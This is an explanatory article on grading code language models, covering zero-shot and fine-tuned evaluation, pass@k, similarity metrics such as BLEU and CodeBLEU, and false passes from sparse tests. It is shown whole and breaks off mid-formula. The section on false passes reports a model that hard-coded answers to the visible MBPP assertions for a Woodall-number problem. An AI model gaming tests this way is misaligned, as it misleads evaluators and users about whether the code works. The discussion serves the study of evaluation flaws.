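# Zero-shot and fine-tuned evaluation of code language models, with and without test cases

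## How is a code model graded, and what do zero-shot and fine-tuned mean?

A code language model writes computer programs, usually from a description in English. Researchers measure how well it does this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Two kinds are common. An execution-based benchmark supplies test cases, and a grading program runs the model's answer on them. A reference-only benchmark supplies a human-written solution but no tests, so the grading program can only compare the model's text with that solution.

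Researchers can test a model zero-shot, by putting the problem in its prompt without training it further, or fine-tuned, by first training it on problems that the benchmark's makers released for that purpose. The same models can rank differently under each of the four combinations of these two conditions and the two kinds of grading.

### The parts of one problem

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is a set of 974 small Python tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Crowdworkers with basic Python wrote a problem statement, a function that solves it and three test cases. Hugging Face's *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, the dataset's download page, prints one problem with this prompt: "Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists." The reference solution is three lines long:

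```python
def similar_elements(test_tup1, test_tup2):
    res = tuple(set(test_tup1) & set(test_tup2))
    return (res)
```

The test cases are assertions, Python statements that raise an error if the stated condition is false. All three follow the pattern `assert set(similar_elements(a, b)) == set(c)`, with these values:

| `a` | `b` | `c` |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5, 6) | (5, 7, 4, 10) | (4, 5) |
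| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 4, 3, 7) | (3, 4) |
| (11, 12, 14, 13) | (17, 15, 14, 13) | (13, 14) |

That is the whole problem, apart from some bookkeeping fields. Suppose a model answers with a function of the same name that returns `[x for x in a if x in b]`. The answer shares almost no text with the reference, but it passes all three assertions because each one converts the result to a set before comparing it. A grader that had only the reference would mark it down.

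The English sentence doesn't give the function's name, which appears only in the reference and the tests. A model given only the sentence would have to guess the name, and a wrong guess would fail every assertion. Austin and colleagues therefore include in the prompt the same assertions that they use for grading. A model could write code that fits only those assertions, but their largest model solved only three more problems with all three assertions in the prompt than with one. HumanEval, a Python benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, keeps the grading tests out of the prompt. Its prompt is the opening of a function, with the name, the arguments and a docstring (the comment that describes what a function does).

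A benchmark also has splits. MBPP has 374 problems for fine-tuning, 500 for testing, 90 for validation (checking progress during training) and 10 to serve as worked examples in prompts. The last part is the grading program, which builds the prompts, collects the answers and runs them. EvalScope, a grading program in current use, by default runs MBPP with three worked examples in the prompt and allows 20 seconds per problem. Changing either setting may change a model's score.

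### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned

In a zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains the problem and no solved examples. In a few-shot evaluation, a few solved problems in the same format come before the new one. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning on the benchmark changes the weights because researchers train the model further on the benchmark's training split before grading it on the test split.

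Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) describe APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding websites, in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. They trained models to predict the entire reference solution from the problem statement, making ten passes over the training data. Austin and colleagues had only 374 examples and stopped after 100 small updates.

A zero-shot score estimates what a user gets from the model without any preparation, and it depends partly on whether the model answers in a form the grader can use. Worked examples make this easier by showing the form. A fine-tuned score estimates how good a starting point the model is for learning a particular task from a particular amount of data. It may also rise because the model picks up the dataset's habits, such as how variables are named, without getting better at programming.

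A few-shot score depends on the prompt as well as the model. In 2021, Austin and colleagues tested their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters, on MBPP. It solved 43.2% of the test problems with no worked examples in the prompt, 55.2% with one and 59.0% with two. The prompts with no examples supplied only the function's name, so the comparison between zero examples and one isn't clean. The choice of examples also mattered. The model solved about 60% of problems with the best set they tried, and far fewer with many others.

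Authors do not use these words consistently, and three older usages can mislead. In *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context*, Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2018) wrote of "near zero-shot conditions" for models they had trained on 100,000 examples of the task, meaning that the test problems came from code repositories absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues labelled one of their APPS runs "1-shot", but the single example was an input and output copied from the problem's own description as a formatting hint, not another problem with its solution. Their model, Codex, is itself fine-tuned, because they trained GPT models further on public Python code from GitHub. But they did not fine-tune it on the benchmark, so its HumanEval results are zero-shot in the sense used here. Results on HumanEval prompts whose docstrings include a sample input and output are also zero-shot, since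 the sample illustrates the problem at hand and doesn't show how to solve one.

### Grading by execution, step by step

The grading program first assembles the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce different programs on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. Higher values produce more varied programs, but more of them are wrong. Chen and colleagues found that for one mid-sized Codex model, a temperature of 0.2 was best when a single sample had to work, and 0.8 was best when only one of a hundred samples had to work.

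A model's raw output needs trimming before grading. Codex would continue past the end of the function, so Chen and colleagues stopped it when it began something new, such as a class, another function or a print statement. Chat models often surround code with explanation, so EvalScope extracts the code between a begin marker and an end marker when the answer contains them.

The program then runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment, because nobody has read the code and it could delete files or contact other machines. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which imitates the host computer's resources so that the program never touches the real ones, and added firewall rules that blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed.

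Inside the sandbox, the program must pass the test cases within a time limit to count as correct. Chen and colleagues allowed 3 seconds on the interview-level problems of APPS, and Codex solved 3.70% of them given a thousand attempts at each. The figure rises to 7.94% if it includes programs that timed out on some tests but failed no others.

Each sampled program counts as correct if it passes every test, and fails if any test produces a syntax error, a crash, a wrong value or a timeout. A wrong program can still pass if the tests cover too few cases.

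### From verdicts to scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define two ways of averaging. Suppose there are $P$ problems, and let $f_p$ be the fraction of problem $p$'s test cases that the model's program passes. Then

$$\text{test-case average} = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_P}{P}, \qquad \text{strict accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of problems with } f_p = 1}{P}.$$

Strict accuracy is the share of problems whose program passes every test. If three problems have four tests each, and their programs pass four, three and none, the test-case average is (1 + 0.75 + 0)/3, or 58%, while strict accuracy is 1/3, or 33%.

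The gap can be much wider. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, passed 14.7% of test cases on the introductory APPS problems in 2021 and fully solved 3.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the average share of test cases passed because strict accuracy was so close to zero that it might hide progress. Chen and colleagues left that average out of their APPS results, which seems the better choice for most purposes, because a program that always prints NO earns partial credit on a yes-or-no problem without solving it.

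Both formulas assume one program per problem. The usual measure for several is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. The direct way to estimate it is to draw $k$ samples per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ (they used 200), count the $c$ samples that pass, and compute for each problem

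$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ samples that all fail, divided by the number of ways to pick any $k$. When fewer than $k$ samples failed, every pick must include a success and the formula gives 1.

With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, and $k = 5$, there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures and 252 ways to choose any five of the ten samples, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which treats $c/n$ as the true chance of success, is biased and here gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832.

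The shortcut's estimates are too low on average because the grader has only the success rate of ten samples, which varies by luck, and not the true chance. If the true chance were known to be 0.3, the shortcut would correctly give 0.832. But if someone repeats the ten-sample experiment many times with that same true chance, the shortcut's answers average 0.760, while those of the formula above average 0.832. Any single estimate from either method can still be too high or too low.

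Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is right on average by summing over every possible value of $c$, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The fraction in the formula is the share of all groups of $k$ samples, out of the $n$ drawn, in which every sample failed. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, all the samples in any given group fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging over the groups does not change that, even though they overlap, so the expected value of the fraction is also $(1-p)^k$, the true probability that $k$ fresh samples all fail. The shortcut's bias shrinks as $n$ grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when $n$ was more than five times $k$.

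A pass@k score means little without its $k$. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 72.3% with 100. Austin and colleagues report a headline score of 59.6% on MBPP, but they count a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passes, and only about one sample in six solved its problem. Most of the gap between 59.6% and 28.8% could therefore come from the number of attempts. Models have far surpassed both systems since 2021, but comparing scores with different values of $k$ is still misleading.

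### How seven benchmarks came to be built

Seven benchmarks recur in papers on these questions. In the table, exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference, and BLEU is a machine-translation score based on how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference.

| Benchmark | Task | Problems and splits | Test cases | Usual grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | Python function from its opening lines and docstring | 164, no training split | 7.7 per problem on average | Execution |
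| MBPP (2021) | Short Python function from a sentence and assertions | 974: 374 fine-tuning, 500 test, 90 validation, 10 for prompts | 3 per problem | Execution |
| APPS (2021) | Python program from a full problem statement | 5,000 training, 5,000 test | 21.2 per test problem on average, some with two | Execution |
| CONCODE (2018) | Java method from a comment and its class | 100,000 training, 2,000 validation, 2,000 test | None | Exact match, BLEU |
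| CoNaLa (2018) | Python snippet from a programmer's question | 2,379 training, 500 test | None | BLEU |
| Django (2015) | One line of Python from an English description | 16,000 training, 1,000 validation, 1,805 test | None | Exact match, BLEU |
| Hearthstone (2016) | Python class from the text of a game card | 533 training, 66 validation, 66 test | None | Exact match, BLEU |

The four reference-only sets lack tests because of where their data came from. Django, for example, was built for the reverse task, describing code in English. In *Learning to Generate Pseudo-code from Source Code using Statistical Machine Translation*, Oda, Fudaba and colleagues (2015) wanted to turn Python into English for beginners, and hired one engineer to describe 18,805 Python statements from the Django web framework. The output was English, so a translation score was a natural way to grade it. Later researchers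 reversed the pairs and generated the code from the descriptions, but there was little to execute, because an isolated line that begins an if-statement, for instance, does nothing by itself.

Ling, Grefenstette and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Predictor Networks for Code Generation*, were among those who used Django in that direction, and they made the Hearthstone set from an open-source version of the card game. They acknowledged that code can be correct without matching the reference, and knew that researchers who generate database queries already graded the queries by running them. They did not grade the card code this way because many cards act only under some condition, or at random. For example, a card that puts a random card in the player's hand has no single expected output to compare with.

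CoNaLa comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, had annotators separate the lines that carry out the questioner's intent from the "context", meaning the imports and variable definitions the code needs to run. More than a third of the Python annotations had context. The resulting pairs of English and code are clean, but the snippets often won't run alone.

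For CONCODE, Iyer and colleagues collected commented methods from about 33,000 Java repositories. They replaced each method's name with the word "function", replaced text strings with constants and renamed local variables to a standard pattern. These changes make the text easier to learn and match, but they also make the method less like the code in its original program.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex's training data covered a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Writing problems by hand keeps a set small, and HumanEval, with 164 problems, has no training portion. To fine-tune Codex on similar tasks, they had to gather training problems from contest websites and open-source projects.

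### Why the grading method and the training condition go together

According to the dataset papers, the training split makes up between 80% (Hearthstone) and 96% (CONCODE) of the data in the four reference-only sets, while HumanEval has no training split. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU CoNaLa, the Code/Natural Language Challenge* instructs entrants to train a system on the supplied pairs, which include some 600,000 mined automatically, and then submit answers for scoring by BLEU.

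The reasons for this are mostly historical. The neural networks of 2016 to 2018 could not write Python or Java until someone trained them on the dataset in question, so a zero-shot test would have measured nothing. Training required thousands of pairs of code and descriptions, which developers could collect in bulk only where people had already written the two together. Nobody had written tests for these pairs. By 2021, large models had learned to program from general training data, so a small set of carefully written problems with tests was enough to grade them, and a training split was optional.

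The practice continued after the original reason for it was gone. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of code benchmarks, adopted CONCODE, which has 100,000 training examples, as its task for generating code from text. *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) still evaluates on CONCODE, CoNaLa and Hearthstone, and takes its training and test splits for CONCODE and Hearthstone from the original papers.

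This tendency has exceptions. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) uses CONCODE, a reference-only benchmark, to compare ways of prompting a chat model without fine-tuning it. MBPP and APPS have both tests and training splits, and Austin and colleagues ran MBPP with and without fine-tuning. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, whose weights were public, but tested GPT-3 few-shot because its weights were not. Their results table includes all of these models, so a difference between two rows may come from the model or from whether it was fine-tuned.

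Results from different benchmarks are harder to compare because both the grading and the training can differ. Suppose one paper fine-tunes two models on CONCODE and reports that the first has the higher BLEU score, while another tests the same two models zero-shot on HumanEval and finds that the second has the higher pass@1. The reversal could come from the grading, the training, the programming language, or the kind of problem. To separate the effects of grading and training, a researcher has to hold one fixed and vary the other. MBPP and APPS allow this directly because they supply both reference solutions and tests, so a researcher can grade each answer both ways, before and after fine-tuning.

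## What does similarity to a reference solution measure?

A similarity score takes little computation and needs no sandbox, but it measures resemblance to one person's program. The score can therefore be high for a wrong answer or low for a correct one.

### Exact match and BLEU

Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, is the strictest comparison. Some graders normalise the text first, such as by removing extra spaces, and some benchmarks for database queries compare the queries part by part. If the reference is correct, an identical answer is correct too, so exact match almost never accepts a wrong program. However, it rejects a great many correct programs, and these errors are called false rejections. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, graded ten models on HumanEval and on a cleaned-up MBPP test set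 of 257 problems. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the tests on 80.2% of the MBPP problems but matched the reference exactly on only one (0.4%).

BLEU gives partial credit. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it as a stand-in for human judges of machine translation, because developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes and human evaluations took weeks. It works with n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For each length from one to four, the grader computes a precision:

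$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the answer that also occur in the reference}}{\text{all n-grams in the answer}}.$$

An n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. For the reference "The cat is on the mat", this limit lowers the $p_1$ of the nonsense answer "the the the the the the the" from 1 to 2/7.

The score combines the four precisions with a brevity penalty, BP:

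$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference. BLEU penalizes short answers because a short fragment can have perfect precision. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. For a whole test set, the grader adds up the n-gram counts over all problems before dividing, so a benchmark's BLEU score is not the average of its problems' scores.

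Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) gives the example of a seven-token reference and an answer with only the fourth token wrong. Every run of four tokens includes the error, so the answer scores zero unless the grader applies one of several smoothing formulas. Many programs in CoNaLa, the set of Python snippets from Stack Overflow, are about that short.

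### A wrong program that outscores a correct one

Suppose the task is to add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the last line of the reference solution is:

```python
return sum(x * x for x in nums if x % 2 == 0)
```

One model copies this line but gets one token wrong, so that its program adds up the squares of the odd numbers instead:

```python
return sum(x * x for x in nums if x % 2 == 1)
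```

Another model writes a correct loop:

```python
total = 0
for x in nums:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        total += x * x
return total
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the reference and the loop both return 20, and the wrong copy returns 10. If each name, number, operator, bracket and colon is one token, and line breaks don't count, the reference and the wrong copy have 17 tokens each and the loop has 22. The BLEU calculation is then:

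| | Wrong copy | Correct loop |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 16/17 | 14/22 |
| $p_2$ | 14/16 | 10/21 |
| $p_3$ | 13/15 | 7/20 |
| $p_4$ | 12/14 | 4/19 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU × 100 | 88.4 | 38.7 |

The wrong program scores 50 BLEU points higher than the correct loop, and exact match gives both programs zero. The loop's BLEU score is as high as it is partly because the loop happens to use the same variable name as the reference. Renaming `x` to `n` would not change the program's behavior, but it would lower the score to 14.6.

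The result follows from two facts about programs. First, many programs compute the same function, and the reference is only one of them. Second, changing a single token can change what a program does on almost every input, but only the few n-grams containing that token stop matching the reference. Such an error lowers the score less in a longer program. One wrong token in the middle of a 100-token program still leaves a BLEU score of about 97.

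Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU misjudges individual sentences, but argued that it only has to agree with human judges on average over a test set. They argued that the errors cancel out because the references come from human translators with different styles, and found that one reference per sentence could be enough if they did not all come from the same translator. For code, this argument holds if a model's departures from the reference are random. But a model that habitually writes loops where the references have one-liners loses points each time, and a larger test set doesn't correct that bias.

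The same difficulty affects training. KC and Morrison (2023) note in their survey, *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation*, that standard training penalises every correct program except the one in the training data.

### CodeBLEU adds structure

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair BLEU by comparing the structure of the two programs as well as their text. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

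$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1 B + w_2 K + w_3 S + w_4 D, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 1$$

- $B$ is the ordinary BLEU score.
- $K$, the keyword part, looks only at single tokens and counts each keyword of the language, such as `return` or `if`, five times as heavily as other tokens.
- $S$ compares abstract syntax trees, which show how the expressions and statements of a program nest inside each other. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the answer. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves of the trees, so names make no difference.
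- $D$ compares data flow, meaning which variables each variable gets its value from. It is the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in the answer, after a step that gives the variables standard names.

Ren and colleagues start with equal weights of 0.25 but recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts most of the weight on structure.

They motivate the data-flow part with a function that should return the mean of an array, and an answer that returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax trees match completely, but the data flow differs, so this part of the score detects the bug. It misses the bug in the example above, where the wrong token is a constant. The two trees have the same shape and the same values flow between the same variables, so both structural parts are 100. The keyword part is 97.0, and CodeBLEU is 96.4 with equal weights and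 98.5 with the recommended ones. The wrong program therefore scores higher on CodeBLEU than on BLEU. Even if the correct loop's tree and data flow matched the reference perfectly, its two text parts would limit its CodeBLEU to 79.4 with equal weights and 91.8 with the recommended ones, still below the wrong program.

### How similarity scores compare with test results

Hendrycks and colleagues checked BLEU against test results on APPS in 2021. They compared each generated program with every human solution to its problem and kept the highest BLEU score. The table shows these scores for two fine-tuned models, along with the share of problems each model solved.

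| Difficulty | GPT-2 0.1B: BLEU | GPT-2 0.1B: solved | GPT-Neo 2.7B: BLEU | GPT-Neo 2.7B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26.8 | 1.00% | 27.1 | 3.90% |
| Interview | 29.7 | 0.33% | 29.1 | 0.57% |
| Competition | 30.2 | 0.00% | 29.3 | 0.00% |

BLEU scores rise with problem difficulty for both models, while the share of problems they solve falls to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain the rise. Harder problems may need more routine code, such as code that reads the input, and any attempt would share that code with the human solutions.

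They also conclude that BLEU wrongly makes GPT-Neo look like the worse model. It does so on the two harder levels, but it ranks the models correctly on the introductory problems, and their scores differ by less than one point at every level. It is safer to conclude that BLEU barely distinguishes the models, although GPT-Neo solved almost three times as many problems overall. This happened even though APPS has about 23 human solutions per problem on average, far more than most reference-only benchmarks.

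The APPS comparison is between averages, whereas Chen and colleagues compared individual answers to the same problem, which matters when picking the best of several samples. They computed BLEU for all the HumanEval samples from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model at temperature 0.8, and plotted the scores of correct and wrong samples separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so no cut-off score would have separated the correct samples from the wrong ones. Four problems are few, and the plots do not give an error rate, but the samples labelled wrong were certainly wrong, because each had failed a test that the reference solution passes.

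For each MBPP problem, Austin and colleagues measured the share of their 137-billion-parameter model's samples that passed the tests and the average BLEU score of all the samples. They found little correlation between the two across problems, so a high BLEU score on a problem was a poor indicator that the model could solve it.

Benchmarks are mainly used to rank models, though, and BLEU does this better than these findings suggest. Naik's 2024 results cover ten models, which make 45 pairs. BLEU and the tests put 44 of these pairs in the same order on HumanEval, and 39 on MBPP. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because two of the models almost never passed the tests and also scored very low on BLEU. The disagreements can be serious, however. On MBPP, CodeQwen, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 31.7 on BLEU to GPT-4's 30.1, but it passed the tests on only 61.9% of the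 problems, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4. Newer models have since overtaken both, but BLEU could still make the same error because it has not changed.

### How similarity scores compare with programmers' ratings

CoNaLa and Hearthstone, a set of Python classes for game cards, have no tests, so Evtikhiev and Sokolov used human ratings to check the metrics. Programmers rated snippets from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with 3 meaning that the code needed slight changes. They rated the models' answers and the reference solutions together, without knowing which was which. For CoNaLa, between 12 and 16 programmers gave ratings (the paper gives both numbers), and each generated snippet received about 4.5 ratings. For Hearthstone, four people rated every snippet.

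Only five models were available for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone, too few to work out how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore built synthetic models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's answers, swapping either its worst answers for the best available ones to the same problems or its best for the worst. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone, including the real ones. For each pair of models, they resampled the problems 1,000 times to test whether the difference in the metric was statistically significant, and did the same for the human ratings.

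The next table shows how often raters disagreed with the metric on pairs of CoNaLa models whose scores differed significantly. Raters disagreed if they preferred the lower-scoring model or if their ratings showed no significant difference. ChrF, another translation metric, compares runs of one to six characters, so it gives some credit for a partly correct name.

| Difference in score | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
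|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Papers have claimed progress based on a single BLEU point, but Evtikhiev and Sokolov advise researchers not to trust a difference of less than five points on CoNaLa or two points on Hearthstone. Their results suggest a larger margin for BLEU. On CoNaLa, the difference would have to be about ten points to keep raters' disagreement with BLEU below 5%. On Hearthstone, no threshold they tried was enough, because the raters disagreed with BLEU on 24.4% of the pairs that differed by two to four points and on 27.3% of those that differed by more. The Hearthstone result may not hold for other models, since all the models tested were mixtures of the same two systems, whose answers the raters found about equally good.

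A lack of difference in BLEU is even less informative. When the BLEU scores of two CoNaLa models did not differ significantly, the raters still saw a significant difference 85.5% of the time. Among the real models, Codex, prompted with only three worked examples, scored 33.0 on BLEU, and a version of tranX, a model trained on CoNaLa, scored 33.1. On a scale of 0 to 100, the raters gave Codex 59.9 and tranX 40.1.

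Average scores can also hide how often a model is right, which is what a user would care about most. Evtikhiev and Sokolov imagine one model whose every answer scores 50 and another whose answers score 100 half the time and zero the other half. Both average 50, but the second would be right half the time, while the first might never produce anything useful. For example, when the task was to join the strings in a list, one real model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which scored 48 even though it doesn't join the strings and gets the list wrong.

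CodeBLEU did better in a study by Ren and colleagues, where ten judges rated answers from 1 to 5. On CONCODE, the Java benchmark, CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.977 and BLEU's was 0.967. But these correlations were calculated from four systems, and any score that puts four systems of very different quality in the right order will correlate strongly with the ratings. Evtikhiev and Sokolov used many more pairs and found that CodeBLEU was not clearly better than the translation metrics.

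Ren and colleagues also tested bug fixing, in which a model must repair a faulty Java function. The weakest system scored 90.35 on BLEU, although only 3% of its answers matched the reference and the judges gave it 1.4 out of 5. The faulty function and its repair are nearly the same text, so a model that changes nothing would also get a high BLEU score. Exact match had a correlation of 0.999 with the judges' scores across three systems, which Ren and colleagues attribute to small bugs usually having only one natural fix. This makes exact match a reasonable metric for such tasks, but it is a poor one for tasks with many sensible answers.

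### Comparing embeddings instead of tokens

A newer family of metrics drops the requirement that tokens be identical. *CodeBERTScore* uses a neural network trained on code to turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context. The grader pairs each token of the answer $\hat{y}$ with the most similar token of the reference $y$, and averages these similarities to get a precision $P$. It then does the same from the reference's side to get a recall $R$:

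$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{j} \max_i\, \text{sim}(y_i, \hat{y}_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \max_j\, \text{sim}(y_i, \hat{y}_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Two variables with different names but similar roles can now count as a near match. KC and Morrison report that the metric's developers claimed it correlated better with both human preference and correctness than all earlier metrics.

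Naik tested the claim about correctness on the answers of the same ten models. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A much simpler measure did slightly better, at 0.19. This was edit similarity, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other (the Levenshtein distance, $\text{lev}$):

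$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}.$$

Renaming variables has little effect on CodeBERTScore. When Naik gave the variables in the answers generic names, the average score fell only from 0.879 to 0.847. But nearly all answers score high. On MBPP, a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama passed the tests on 2.7% of the problems and had a CodeBERTScore $F_1$ of 0.755, while GPT-4 passed on 80.2% and had 0.862. CodeBERTScore ranked GPT-4 above CodeQwen, which BLEU did not, but only by 0.005. The metric compares token embeddings, and the constants 0 and 1 have very similar embeddings, even where the choice between them decides whether a program works.

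CrystalBLEU leaves out the most frequent n-grams so that unrelated programs don't score higher for sharing brackets and keywords. But in Naik's results, at least half of all answers scored zero on CrystalBLEU, and it distinguished between models less well than plain BLEU.

### What similarity is still good for

Similarity scores have a large practical advantage because they don't require running the code. A grader can compare two snippets that lack their imports, depend on a private database or belong to a program that takes hours to build. Evtikhiev and Sokolov add that someone has to write new tests for every new language and domain, while a similarity metric needs only reference solutions.

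They also argue that tests cannot rank weak models that fail nearly all of them. This was a fair point in 2022, but it is much weaker now because, by 2024, several models with about 7 billion parameters passed the tests on more than half of the HumanEval problems.

Their remaining argument is for partial credit. For the task "Get rid of None values in dictionary d", they compare two failures. One builds a filtered dictionary but has an extra bracket, and the other is `list(d.values())`, which doesn't filter anything. Both fail every test, but a programmer could repair the first far more quickly. If a model produces drafts for people to correct, a score that reflects how much correction they need would be useful.

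Naik's study offers limited support for using similarity in this way. CodeBERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with editing effort, but Naik measured effort as the edit similarity between the answer and the reference, without timing anyone editing code. The correlation therefore shows that two measures of textual similarity agree. A programmer who receives a correct loop doesn't need to edit it, even if it differs greatly from the reference.

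The practical advantage of similarity is greatest in repository-level completion, where a model fills in the next line or block of an existing project and may need to know about code in other files. *Green AI* (2026), a study of code completion, uses tests for the small, self-contained problems in McEval but similarity for RepoBench, whose problems come from whole repositories. Running the RepoBench code would have required resolving each project's dependencies and building complete systems, which would have limited the scale of the study.

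Exact match and edit similarity remain standard for this task. *CARET* (2026) uses exact match as its main measure and edit similarity as its second. Under exact match, it counts a completion as correct if the first non-comment line is identical to the original line. *CARET* also tests whether its gains are statistically significant, which addresses one of Evtikhiev and Sokolov's complaints. A significance test can show that one system reproduces more original lines than another, but not that its code works more often.

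Exact match rejects fewer correct answers on a single line than on a whole function, because the surrounding code has already fixed the variable names and often only one or two continuations make sense. Some benchmarks narrow the choice further. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) introduces a set of 999 statements from 93 repositories, and one version cuts each statement at a random character, so the model has to complete a partly typed statement.

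Even so, similarity scores can be misleading for short lines, as in the longer example. Suppose the original line is `if count > limit:`. The completion `if count < limit:` reverses the condition but differs by only one character out of 17, so its edit similarity is 94%. The completion `if limit < count:` means the same as the original but has an edit similarity of 47%.

*Better Call Grep* (2026) studies how to find relevant code elsewhere in a repository. Besides comparing the text of the generated code with the reference solution, it extracts the function and variable names from both and compares them as sets, ignoring order. This suits the paper's purpose better than comparing text alone because it shows whether the model found the right function in another file. It cannot show whether the model used the function correctly, since `a - b` and `b - a` contain the same names.

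Some researchers run the code as well. *RepoShapley* (2026), which selects the parts of a repository to show a model, scores completions by exact match, edit similarity and unit tests. With all three scores for the same completions, one can count how many pass the tests without exactly matching the reference solution, and how many nearly match it but fail the tests.

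## How far do too few test cases inflate a score?

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs in the test cases, but nothing about other inputs. Problem 11 of MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. It has three test cases:

```python
assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda","a") == "bcd"
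assert remove_Occ("PHP","P") == "H"
```

One task is to remove the first and last occurrences of a given character from a string. In each test string the character occurs exactly twice, so a function that deletes every occurrence passes all three tests. Given "hellolloll" and the letter l, however, it returns "heoo" instead of "helollol". In 2021, every solution that Austin and colleagues sampled from their largest model made this mistake. A wrong program that passes every test supplied is a false pass.

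To estimate how common false passes were, Austin and colleagues picked 50 of the 500 test problems and wrote harder test cases for them. The model solved 33 of the 50 with the original tests but only 29 with the harder tests added, so about 12% of the apparent solutions were false. With only 33 solved problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%. The count is also lenient, because a problem still counted as solved if just one of 80 samples passed the harder tests.

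Some false passes occur because the prompt includes the assertions used for grading. One problem asks whether a number is a Woodall number, which is a number of the form $n \cdot 2^n - 1$, such as 1, 7, 23, 63, 159 or 383. Its tests expect True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Austin and colleagues describe such hard-coding as very occasional.

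### Why extra tests help less than the arithmetic suggests

If a wrong program gives the right answer on each test with probability $q$, and the tests are independent, it passes all $t$ tests with probability $q^t$. For $q = 1/2$, this probability is 25% with two tests, 12.5% with three and 0.1% with ten. APPS, a set of problems from coding websites, averages about 21 tests per problem, and with 21 tests the probability is less than one in two million.

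Real tests are not independent, partly because people write similar ones. If a program that deletes every occurrence passes the "hello" test, it is certain to pass the "PHP" test too. Wrong programs also differ in how wrong they are. Suppose half of them give the right answer on 90% of inputs and the other half on 10%, for an average of 50%. About 17% of them will pass ten tests, because the nearly correct half does so with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The formula with $q = 1/2$ predicts only 0.1%. The first few tests remove the bad programs, and each later test is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

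Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, describe this overlap with a formula from survey sampling. If the average correlation between the results of any two tests is $\rho$, then $n$ tests are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

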